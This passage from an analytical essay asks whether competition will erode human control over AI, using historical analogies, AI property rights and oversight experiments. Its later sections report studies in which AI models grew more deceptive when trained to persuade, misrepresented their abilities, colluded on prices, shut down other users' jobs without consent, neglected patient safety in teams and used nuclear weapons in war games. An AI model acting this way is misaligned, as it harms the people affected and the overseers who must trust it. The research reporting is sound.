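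Kaufmann and Pape explain Britain's persistence mostly through domestic politics. The campaign's core supporters were Protestant Dissenters, who were outside the established Church and saw slavery as part of a wider corruption that endangered England's soul. They were a small minority, but the main parties were so evenly matched that their votes often mattered. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that societies almost never make large sacrifices purely to help foreigners. A rule that reserved jobs for humans would help the voters themselves, so it should need less political luck to survive.

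The case has limits as evidence about AI. Kaufmann and Pape chose it because it is the most expensive international moral effort in modern history, and they found no other clear example. Britain was also the strongest naval power throughout, and a loss of 1.78% of income is like being about one year behind in economic growth. A country can afford a principle at that price for a very long time, but this is little evidence about whether it could afford one that halved its output.

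### Keeping AI out of ownership

In the wage models, reserving ownership for people looked much cheaper than reserving jobs. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* disputes this. It compares AI that cannot own property or make contracts to serfs and other unfree workers, and cites research which found that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's industrial output by 39% to 86% and its total output by nearly 18%. Unfree workers have little reason to work hard or invent anything, since their owner takes the proceeds, and they can't move to where their work is most valuable. An AI company might, for example, forbid its best model to do research for a competitor. It is also hard to hold workers legally accountable if they can't sign contracts or pay damages.

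The essay acknowledges that serfdom and slavery were often very profitable for the owners, which helps explain why they lasted so long despite making everyone else poorer. Russia still had serfdom when it drove out Napoleon in 1812. It abolished serfdom in 1861, five years after losing the Crimean War. Again, a state that had fallen behind changed its policy and survived.

The argument about effort works only if AI has aims of its own, and the essay assumes that it will. If AI wants what its owners want, it will work just as hard without wages. The argument about misallocation doesn't need that assumption, but governments could reduce misallocation more simply than by letting AI own property, for instance by making companies rent out their models on equal terms. So if AI is aligned, barring it from ownership should do a country little harm.

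If AI does have its own aims, giving it property would also be a gamble on growth. In the essay's example, AI agents end up consuming half of all resources, so people come out ahead only once the economy is more than twice as large as it would otherwise be. If AI rights raised growth from 18% to 20% a year, reaching that point would take about 41 years, or longer if the AI agents' share kept rising.

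Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue for AI rights on different grounds, as a way to avoid war between people and misaligned AI. In their model, each side gets 3,000 if both keep the peace and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever one side does, the other does better by attacking, so both attack. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts could enforce small deals, such as computing power in exchange for a new vaccine. If each deal is worth 3 to both sides, then after 1,667 deals each side has earned more from trade than it would have from a surprise attack. For this to work, AI must be able to own what it earns and sue anyone who harms it. Salib and Goldstein recall that foreigners became reluctant to trade with Portuguese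 merchants because Portugal's Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism.

In the model, rights could make peace possible, but they don't guarantee it. Even with rights, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, since it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein say that if the parties value later deals less than earlier ones, it will generally just take more deals for peace to be the better choice. But if each deal counts for even 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth only 3,000, and attacking is better. Very frequent deals would ease this problem, because each would lose hardly any value relative to the last. Salib and Goldstein also accept that their argument fails in the long run if people have nothing left that AI wants to buy, which is what the competitive argument predicts.

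A country could therefore lose little by denying AI the right to own property if AI is aligned, but doing so could be dangerous if it isn't. Granting that right risks letting AI gradually buy up what people own. A country could compromise, for instance by letting AI earn computing power but not own land or control companies.

Whether AI deserves such rights is a separate question from what they would cost. Keeping women and black people out of the professions was wrong regardless of its effect on output. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. They add that equal status need not mean equal treatment. For example, if anyone could mass-produce minds that reliably supported a cause, society would have to either change one person,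 one vote or regulate the production of minds. They also see a plausible case for letting existing people keep control of a significant fraction of all accessible resources, such as 10%.

If many voters came to believe that AI has interests that matter, they might end discrimination against it even if that discrimination cost the country nothing. Britain gave up its very profitable slave trade partly because enough of its people thought it was wrong. Humans could lose their protected position this way without any pressure from a rival.

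## What history shows about people whose labour is not needed

A law that favours people over AI lasts only as long as the state has some reason to enforce it. According to the competitive argument, states treat their citizens tolerably well largely because they need them, so that reason will disappear once AI can do what citizens do. No state has ever been able to do without its citizens, but some have needed them much less than others, and in every rich country millions of people live on other people's work.

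### How being needed gives people leverage

Kulveit and colleagues describe how a state's dependence on its citizens gives them influence over it. Most governments depend on taxes from people's work, so a government that lets its people become sick or uneducated reduces its own income. Soldiers and police come from the population and can refuse to fire on a crowd, so it is risky for a government to harm that population too badly. Officials use their own judgement when they apply the law, so they can soften a harsh rule. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. AI could supply the income, force and administration that governments now get from people, and could help a government detect and break up protests before they grew large.

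People have less hold over their rulers when the state depends less on their work. Suppose that bad government makes people 20% less productive. A state that gets 90% of its revenue from their work would lose 18% of its total revenue, which would worry most rulers. If the state gets only 10% of its revenue that way, it would lose 2%, and its rulers might accept that in return for a quieter population.

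*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) names this problem after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poor citizens and bad governments. Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling. They accept that Enlightenment ideas and growing wealth also made states more humane, but think incentives matter most in the long run. For example, parents may always want human teachers, but a government that earns nothing from educated workers has little reason to pay for schools. This example works only if parents can't vote the government out, so a lot depends on whether elections can still constrain governments once the economic incentive has gone.

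### Soldiers, votes and taxes

The best-known account of how states came to depend on their people is the sociologist Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). Tilly argued that European states grew mainly because their rulers had to fight wars, which required money and men. Rulers who couldn't seize these had to bargain for them, and in return they often had to accept parliaments, courts and eventually wider political rights.

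Rulers didn't always bargain. Peter the Great conscripted Russian peasants for life and gave them no political rights in return. Tilly argued that rulers in places with few cities and little trade relied on landlords and force instead. The economist Evsey Domar argued that a shortage of labour helped cause Russian serfdom, because landlords tied peasants to the land to stop them leaving for a better offer. Plantation owners needed their slaves more than most employers need their staff. Being needed therefore helps people only if they can withhold what others need from them.

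Conscription is linked just as unevenly to the right to vote. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 in February 1918, two years after introducing conscription for the First World War. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting teenagers to fight in Vietnam. But the British law left out women under 30, who had done much of the work in the munitions factories. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a major war, and Prussia conscripted its men for decades while giving richer voters far more weight. Conscription probably sped up reforms that also had other causes.

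The effect on taxes is easier to measure. *The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) argues that mass armies led to demands for the rich to pay more, since the poor were already risking their lives. According to Michigan Radio, their research covers two centuries of tax data from 20 countries. *Taxation as Compensation*, in the New Rambler Review, reports that in advanced economies that mobilised for the First World War, the top rate of income tax rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920. Governments also needed far more money than usual during the war, so fairness may not explain the whole increase.

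Juliana Londoño Vélez likewise credits war rather than democracy with progressive income taxation, in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). In that study, top tax rates rose substantially in wars in which more than 2% of the population served. In a country of 50 million, that is over a million soldiers, many more than an army of drones would need. Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs* forecasts that the high top rates of the post-war era will not return, partly because drones and professional soldiers are likely to fight future wars.

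Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, analysed up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. Automation could make the rich even harder to tax, because it would give the owners of AI more money to spend on politics and take away workers' ability to strike.

Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960, and the United States did so in 1973. Top tax rates then fell a long way, as this theory would predict. But neither country took the vote away from the people it no longer planned to draft, and both now spend a larger share of national income on social programmes than they did then. So rights can last for half a century after one of their original causes has gone. Both states still needed workers and taxpayers, however, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen if they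 needed neither.

### Oil and democracy

Oil states offer the closest example of what happens when a government's income no longer depends on its people. A fairly small workforce can extract the oil, and foreigners will buy it. Rulers can use the proceeds to keep taxes low, reward supporters and pay for police. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that states which rely on oil exports tend to be less democratic. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* calls his study a landmark.

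Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Weak institutions, for instance, might make a country authoritarian and also limit its industry, leaving it dependent on oil. They therefore followed individual countries over time, using data going back as far as 1800. They found no tendency for countries to become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and in many of their tests the countries became more democratic.

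Andersen and Ross (2014) used the same data in *The Big Oil Change* to argue that both sides were partly right. Most years since 1800 are little use for judging oil's effects, because no country produced even $100 worth per person before 1918, and only four did by 1949. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until governments in the developing world took over their countries' oil industries, mostly in the 1970s. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, this raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

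From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers did. The difference was fivefold when Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers. Haber and Menaldo missed this difference partly because they compared oil states with their own past. Those states had become slightly more democratic, but the rest of the world had become democratic much faster.

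The timing supports the argument about dependence, because governments began to receive the oil money in the 1970s, while the oil didn't change. If the same holds for AI, how much a country's AI earns may matter less than whether the income goes straight to the government, or to a few companies that the government can easily tax.

The measured effect is modest, however. Andersen and Ross estimate that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score on a 100-point democracy scale by 1 point over five years if the effect starts in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it starts in 1984. They think these figures understate the harm, because other studies suggest that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on democracies.

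Masi and Ricciuti found a similar effect in *Oil Discoveries and Democracy*, which compared each of 12 countries with giant oil discoveries to countries that had been similar beforehand but had found no such oil. The discovery made most of these countries less democratic in the long run, but not those where democracy was already strong. Falling production seems to have the opposite effect. According to *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, average democracy scores in 36 countries were flat in the decade before oil production peaked and rose over the following 20 years.

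Smith and Waldner are much more sceptical. They point out that Mexico and Indonesia, both major oil producers and long-standing dictatorships, became democracies at the end of the last century. They argue that any curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even this evidence disappears once they correct for counting only the principalities that survived. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of many earlier studies and found a meaningful negative link between oil and democracy, though it varied considerably between regions and institutions. Oil probably helps autocrats stay in power, but there is little sign that it turns established democracies into autocracies.

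### Norway and the Gulf

When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a free press. It put much of the income into a public fund, which Drago and Laine say is worth over $300,000 per person. They regard Norway as proof that good government can break the resource curse, but doubt that many countries could copy it.

Their own figures suggest that the source of a state's revenue doesn't determine how it treats people. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. Yet in 2024 nearly three quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day. The two countries also differ greatly in revenue per person, so comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea is more informative.

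Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both very poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats who would rule them for decades took power. Both countries later received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, public services expanded rapidly, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

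Eibl and Hertog, in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. Oman's government was fighting a left-wing rebellion in the province of Dhofar and used welfare to win people over. Eibl and Hertog also tested the idea on oil states worldwide. If they are right, Omanis did well because they could endanger their ruler, even though he had little need for their taxes.

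Drago and Laine have three objections to relying on this: the ruler still has an incentive to neglect people, he can return to repression once the danger has passed, and AI surveillance and armed drones could keep any rebellion from becoming dangerous. The last objection seems the strongest, because such technology would remove the reason for generosity that Eibl and Hertog identify. But it applies only to threats of force, and a ruler who depends on the loyalty of relatives, clergy or a ruling party might still have to share.

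The Gulf monarchies are also some of the best evidence against the idea that states look after the people whose work they need. Eibl notes in *Why are there different welfare states in the Middle East* that the Gulf states with abundant resources and little labour of their own have all established generous welfare systems. Yet in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens are only around a tenth of the population. Foreigners do most of the work in private firms, but they receive far fewer benefits and usually have to leave if they lose their jobs. These states spend much more on their citizens, even though they need the foreigners' labour more.

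Gulf citizens therefore depend largely on their citizenship for protection, and most have little say over who keeps it. In 2024 the emir of Kuwait suspended the elected parliament. The government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, which put their claims on the state in doubt. This is close to what relative disempowerment might look like, but it is a fairly small-scale test, since a rich state can easily support a few hundred thousand citizens.

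### Horses

In the 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses, whose role in farming shrank and then disappeared when tractors arrived. Machines at first made horses more useful, so the previous century was a poor guide to their future. Railways carried more goods, and horses had to haul those goods to and from the stations. The number of horses and mules in the United States reached about 26 million in the late 1910s. By 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors had spread, it had fallen to about 3 million, a decline of nearly 5% a year.

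Gregory Clark, another economist, observed in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always a wage at which horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed. This is Barnett's argument about subsistence wages, applied to horses. Horses also competed with people for land, since growing their feed took up more than a fifth of American cropland. Few owners had anything against horses, but they mostly stopped breeding replacements and sold the old ones for slaughter.

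The main weakness of the comparison with horses is that horses never owned property or voted, and their owners decided whether they lived. People own the machines that might replace them, at least collectively, and they make the laws, so they could share in the profits from those machines or tax them. The history of horses is therefore a reasonable guide to what could happen to wages, but a poor guide to what voters would do about it. It would become a better guide if people first lost their property and political rights.

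The American Horse Council estimates that the United States has roughly seven million horses today, mostly for riding, racing and company. Their numbers recovered because people became rich enough to keep animals they liked. People might survive in a similar way if AI or its owners were fond of them, but, like horses, they would have no control over their numbers or how they lived.

### People who live on the work of others

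Rich countries spend a great deal on children, pensioners and disabled people who do no paid work, including roughly 8% of national income on public pensions. They care for 90-year-olds with dementia, though they gain almost nothing economically by doing so. States therefore do not serve only people whose labour they need.

Votes explain part of it. In 1984 the demographer Samuel Preston compared the fortunes of the old and the young in the United States. In 1970, 24% of people over 65 were poor, compared with 16% of children under 14. By 1982 the rates were 15% and 23%. Preston thought political influence was one reason, since old people vote and children can't. But when Britain introduced old-age pensions in 1909, most recipients were women, who could not vote in general elections until 1918.

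Those women often had sons who could vote, and who might otherwise have had to support them. Relatives who work strongly protect people who don't. Workers also expect to grow old, so they are partly buying their own pensions with their taxes. Full automation would weaken both explanations. Nobody would have a working relative, and the state couldn't treat a pension as a reward for past work for anyone born too late to have had a job.

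Moral commitment is easiest to see in the care of people with severe disabilities from birth, some of whom will never work or vote. But their families usually campaign for them, so it is hard to tell how much moral commitment could achieve alone. This commitment's record in wartime is mixed. Nazi Germany murdered about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people in 1940 and 1941, partly because officials wanted to free money and hospital beds for the war. Protests by relatives and clergy helped to persuade Hitler to close the programme's gas chambers, but doctors went on killing patients less openly. In France, more than 40,000 psychiatric patients died during the war, largely of hunger, although nobody had ordered their killing. They couldn't supplement their rations as other people did, and few people had the means or will to help.

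Britain was also fighting for its survival, yet it planned a larger welfare state during the war. Competition therefore didn't force every country to abandon people who couldn't contribute. But the French case suggests that when food is scarce, neglect can kill many of them even if the government doesn't want to harm them. If the people in charge still felt a moral commitment to support them, abundance would make it much easier to honour.

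The state now depends on its citizens for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if it paid everyone's income, it would instead have economic leverage over them. Pensioners are already in this position, but they share a country with workers who can put pressure on the state for them by striking, emigrating or refusing to pay taxes.

None of these cases can show how a state would behave if it needed none of its population, because all of these states needed some people. Norway needs its teachers and engineers, Gulf rulers need foreign workers and loyal guards, and even the most repressive governments have needed people to carry out their orders. History also cannot show how long moral commitment or the vote would last without that need, because no entire country has had either without also needing its people.

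The Iranian revolution shows how much it can matter that a ruler still depends on some workers and soldiers. The Shah had enormous oil revenues and one of the strongest armies in the region. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut off most of his exports, and in February 1979 the army's commanders declared themselves neutral. If his oilfields and army had been automated, he might have stayed in power, leaving the people who had tried to remove him at his mercy.

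## Experiments on human oversight and competing AI agents

Small-scale experiments can measure how much a firm or an army would lose by keeping people involved once AI had overtaken them, which can't be learned from history. They can also test whether competition makes AI systems behave worse.

### People, AI and the two together

To find out whether a human supervisor helps, a study has to measure people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI, all on the same task. Most studies don't measure AI alone. They can show that a doctor does better with AI than without it, but a hospital deciding whether to keep the doctor also needs to know how the AI does without the doctor.

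*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). It did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The case where the AI is better is the relevant one for the competitive argument, which assumes AI that is better than people at most work.

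Most of the AI in those experiments predated modern chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. In 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to lift an average performer to about the 70th percentile. Only 171 of the comparisons included AI alone. In those, people with AI fell 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52) short of the better of people alone and AI alone, which would put an average performer at about the 36th percentile.

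The pattern held even though nearly all of these studies were new, which is fairly impressive. But results varied widely between studies, and choosing the better of the two solo performers after seeing the scores gives that performer a small advantage from luck. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the AI in it is probably well behind the best models of late 2026. People would presumably contribute less when working with newer models.

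### Why a check can do more harm than good

Medical trials measure the effect in more familiar units. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) suspected that doctors had simply used the model badly. They built a version that compared its diagnosis with the doctor's and commented on the differences, and tested it with 70 doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors multiple-choice questions to answer first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and its sources.

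| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | 87.5% |

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the gap between AI alone and doctors with AI could be due to chance, so better design may remove much of the loss. The 87.5% in the last row is calculated from counts that Chanda and colleagues report, in which the AI was right in 644 of 736 decisions. With its help, the doctors were right in 608, which is 36 fewer than if they had accepted every answer. They avoided 31 of the AI's 92 errors but went against 67 of its correct answers.

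In general, suppose that an AI is right with probability *q*, and that a supervisor corrects a fraction *c* of its errors but overrules a fraction *w* of its correct answers. Together they are right with probability:

*q*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *q*)*c*

This is higher than *q* only if *w* is less than *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*. The doctors corrected 34% of the AI's errors, so they would have improved on its accuracy only if they had overruled less than 4.8% of its correct answers, but they overruled 10.4%. If the AI had been right 99% of the time, the limit would have been about one correct answer in 300. A supervisor whose skill stays the same can therefore start to reduce accuracy as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors left to correct.

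The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If an AI's rare errors could kill thousands of people, a supervisor who caught a third of them would be worth having despite a great many needless objections. But persuasive errors are hard to catch. When the doctors were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

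Doctors also seem to defer more as they get used to AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Over more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists went from rejecting 30% of the AI's positive findings at first to rejecting 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, with no change in patient deaths. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of those clots may have dissolved, but this doesn't suggest that overruling the AI was usually a good idea.

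For a firm under competitive pressure, time may matter more than accuracy. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* summarises another trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 92 doctors decided how to treat patients. Using GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues took 10 to 11 minutes per case with AI. If AI alone needed one minute, a clinic that required a doctor on every case would handle about a tenth as many cases with the same number of copies of the AI.

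In all of these experiments, a person reviews every decision. None measured the drawbacks of looser control, in which owners let an AI run at full speed but keep the right to replace it.

### Chess

The history of teams of humans and computers in chess spans about 20 years. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the computers offset much of his advantage. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust and which positions to examine more deeply.

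Kasparov concluded that a weak player using a computer and a good method could beat a strong computer. That was true for a while, but chess programs kept improving, and by the mid-2010s it was hard to show that a person's help improved their play at normal speeds. Top correspondence players, who have days for each move and may use computers, now draw nearly all their games. A person may still occasionally find a better move than the program in correspondence chess, but would only make its play worse in a fast game.

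This may happen more slowly outside chess, which has fixed rules, a clear result and no information that only the human has. But computers could already beat nearly everyone at chess when mixed teams did best. An advantage for mixed teams in some job today is therefore weak evidence that people will keep that job.

### Where a person still adds something

People seem to add most when they and the AI do different parts of a job. In *AutoAnalysis*, the combination had better results in studies with some division of labour than in studies where both worked on the same thing. This finding is exploratory, and the two groups of studies may differ in other ways. But it fits the arithmetic above, because a person doing a separate task isn't overruling correct answers.

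*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) cites earlier research which found that clinicians make more practical and cost-effective treatment plans than conversational AI, which tends to recommend more tests and referrals. In the paper's own small study, nine family doctors followed 50.5% of the relevant guidelines unaided and 70.0% after seeing AI suggestions. They mostly used the suggestions selectively. For instance, one doctor rejected advice to start a thyroid drug before a test had confirmed the diagnosis.

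People also remain useful when the hard part is deciding what to work on, as Hall and Myers found in political science. But even if people continue to contribute, their contribution could support few jobs. If a doctor improves the outcome in one case out of ten, and the AI can identify that case, a hospital needs the doctor only for that case. Identifying it may be difficult, however, since an AI that recognised all its own errors would make far fewer of them.

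### Training AI to win an audience

Evidence on whether competition worsens AI's behaviour comes almost entirely from simulations. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by another model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the message that the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each message. A separate model checked the messages for deception. El and Zou instructed the writing models to stay truthful throughout.

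These are the results for the second version. The first column of figures shows how often the trained model beat the same model before training, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Setting and model | Contests won | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
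| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in the campaign statements rose too, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. The small share of social media posts that encouraged harmful behaviour also rose. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the gain in persuasiveness was not limited to the simulated audience.

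The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, refers to Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter in the same setting. The sales results also fit poorly with the idea that AI lies because lying is profitable. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive although it won hardly any more customers, so some of the increase in deception may be a side effect of the training.

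It is also debatable how much this has to do with competition. The training rewards whatever the audience likes, and a monopolist trying to please its customers could train a model the same way. Rivalry would matter if it made firms train harder or check less, which the experiment didn't test. The simulated customers also never received the product. One trained model made up a silicone watch case, and a real seller who did that would face returns, bad reviews and perhaps regulatory action.

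*Evolving Deception* (2026) comes closer to real rivalry, with AI agents that bid against each other for contracts and rewrote their own instructions based on the results. The agents drifted towards misrepresenting their abilities, and honest strategies lost. But the paper acknowledges that its simulation may not capture long-term reputation, which gives real contractors one of their main reasons to be honest. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents in one version of the market began doing cheaper and less accurate work, although nobody had told them how payment worked or given them feedback. If that holds more widely, a market could lower quality without any agent intending it.

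AI sellers may also stop competing. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), a model revised the instructions of AI agents after each round of a simulated market, and the agents settled into stable collusion. Such collusion would raise prices for customers, but the sellers, like a monopolist, could afford to keep human staff. AI might therefore weaken the competition that pushes firms to automate.

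### Agents that share a resource

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that worked for different users but drew on the same limited resource. They compared a team, in which each user had an agent and the agents could talk to one another, with a single agent that served everyone. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings. With Claude Opus 5, the results were:

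- Researchers shared a nightly budget for running AI jobs. The team achieved 30% of the best possible value, and the single agent 64%.
- Programmers wanted their fixes included in a software release before a deadline. The team achieved 81% and the single agent 92%.
- Urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. When the facts about their condition arrived over several calls, the team succeeded for 70% of them and the single agent for 85%.
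- A group shared a food order or a booking, and one member had a special request. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the team.

Most of these losses look more like the result of confusion than of ruthlessness. In the first setting, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents took any action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. Some agents did behave aggressively. GPT and Qwen models shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. This interference was bad for the affected users but not necessarily for the group, since runs with it usually produced more value overall than runs of the same scenario without it.

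Fairly simple rules removed much of the damage. When a leader told the others to do the most valuable jobs first, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised Opus 5's success rate across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. A government could impose similar rules on firms within its borders. But Paliskara and colleagues warn that there may be nobody who can appoint a leader in systems that arise on their own, and the same is true of rival states.

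Smarter agents don't necessarily solve the problem. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) simulated devices that competed for resources such as charging slots. More sophisticated agents helped or harmed the group depending on the capacity available per agent, and overload nearly vanished when resources were plentiful. This matches the economic models, in which people are in most danger when they have to bid against machines for scarce land or energy.

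### Responsibility inside an AI team

A firm staffed by AI could also behave badly without an outside rival. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked either one agent or a team of nine, all running on the same Claude model, to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. The test set had 28 sick patients out of 100, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95%, at $4,000 each, while discharging everyone else at $500, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

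Teams put much less weight on safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sick patients the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents, or about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 35 to 36 points for the next two models and 1 to 5 points for the two weakest. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a company can't tell how a team will behave by testing its members one at a time.

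In the sepsis task, the main cause seems to have been that each agent kept to its own part of the job. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically explained 84% of the gap. Asking agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any agent's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

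This is some evidence for Kulveit's claim that an institution made of obedient AIs may not do what the people in it want. It doesn't show that competition is to blame, because the agents were cooperating, and the conflict between safety and cost was part of the task. A firm could also adopt the remedy without waiting for its rivals. Competition would become the problem if the safer program cost so much more to run that the firm lost its customers.

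### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. In each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

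At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent back down only 25% of the time. Three actions led to all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one case. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action and the accident rule escalated it.

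GPT-5.2's record is the most relevant to the claim that restraint loses. In games without a deadline, it was usually cautious and lost all four games against other models. When a deadline made defeat otherwise certain, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight games. This resembles the two-team argument, in which the side that accepts extra limits is eliminated. However, whether the rivalry led to war also depended on which models were playing. When GPT-5.2 played against itself without a deadline, neither side used a nuclear weapon in 40 turns, although one slowly lost territory.

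The rules also made war more attractive than it is in reality. Every game had a winner, including those that ended in all-out nuclear war. A real leader could lose their family, city and country, and would have to live with the consequences. The games also couldn't test the military part of the competitive argument, that a state with human commanders would lose by being slower, because AI played both sides and the two sides moved simultaneously.

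In other tests, models have been much less willing to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, with different countries in the leading role, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about a crisis or war, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers. Part of the difference from Payne's result comes from counting whole games rather than single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, and if each side had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon in each turn, 47% of games would include at least one use. The rest is probably because a crisis could build up over Payne's games, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked single multiple-choice questions. Neither study had people answer the same questions,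 so it is hard to say whether the models were more warlike than human leaders would be.

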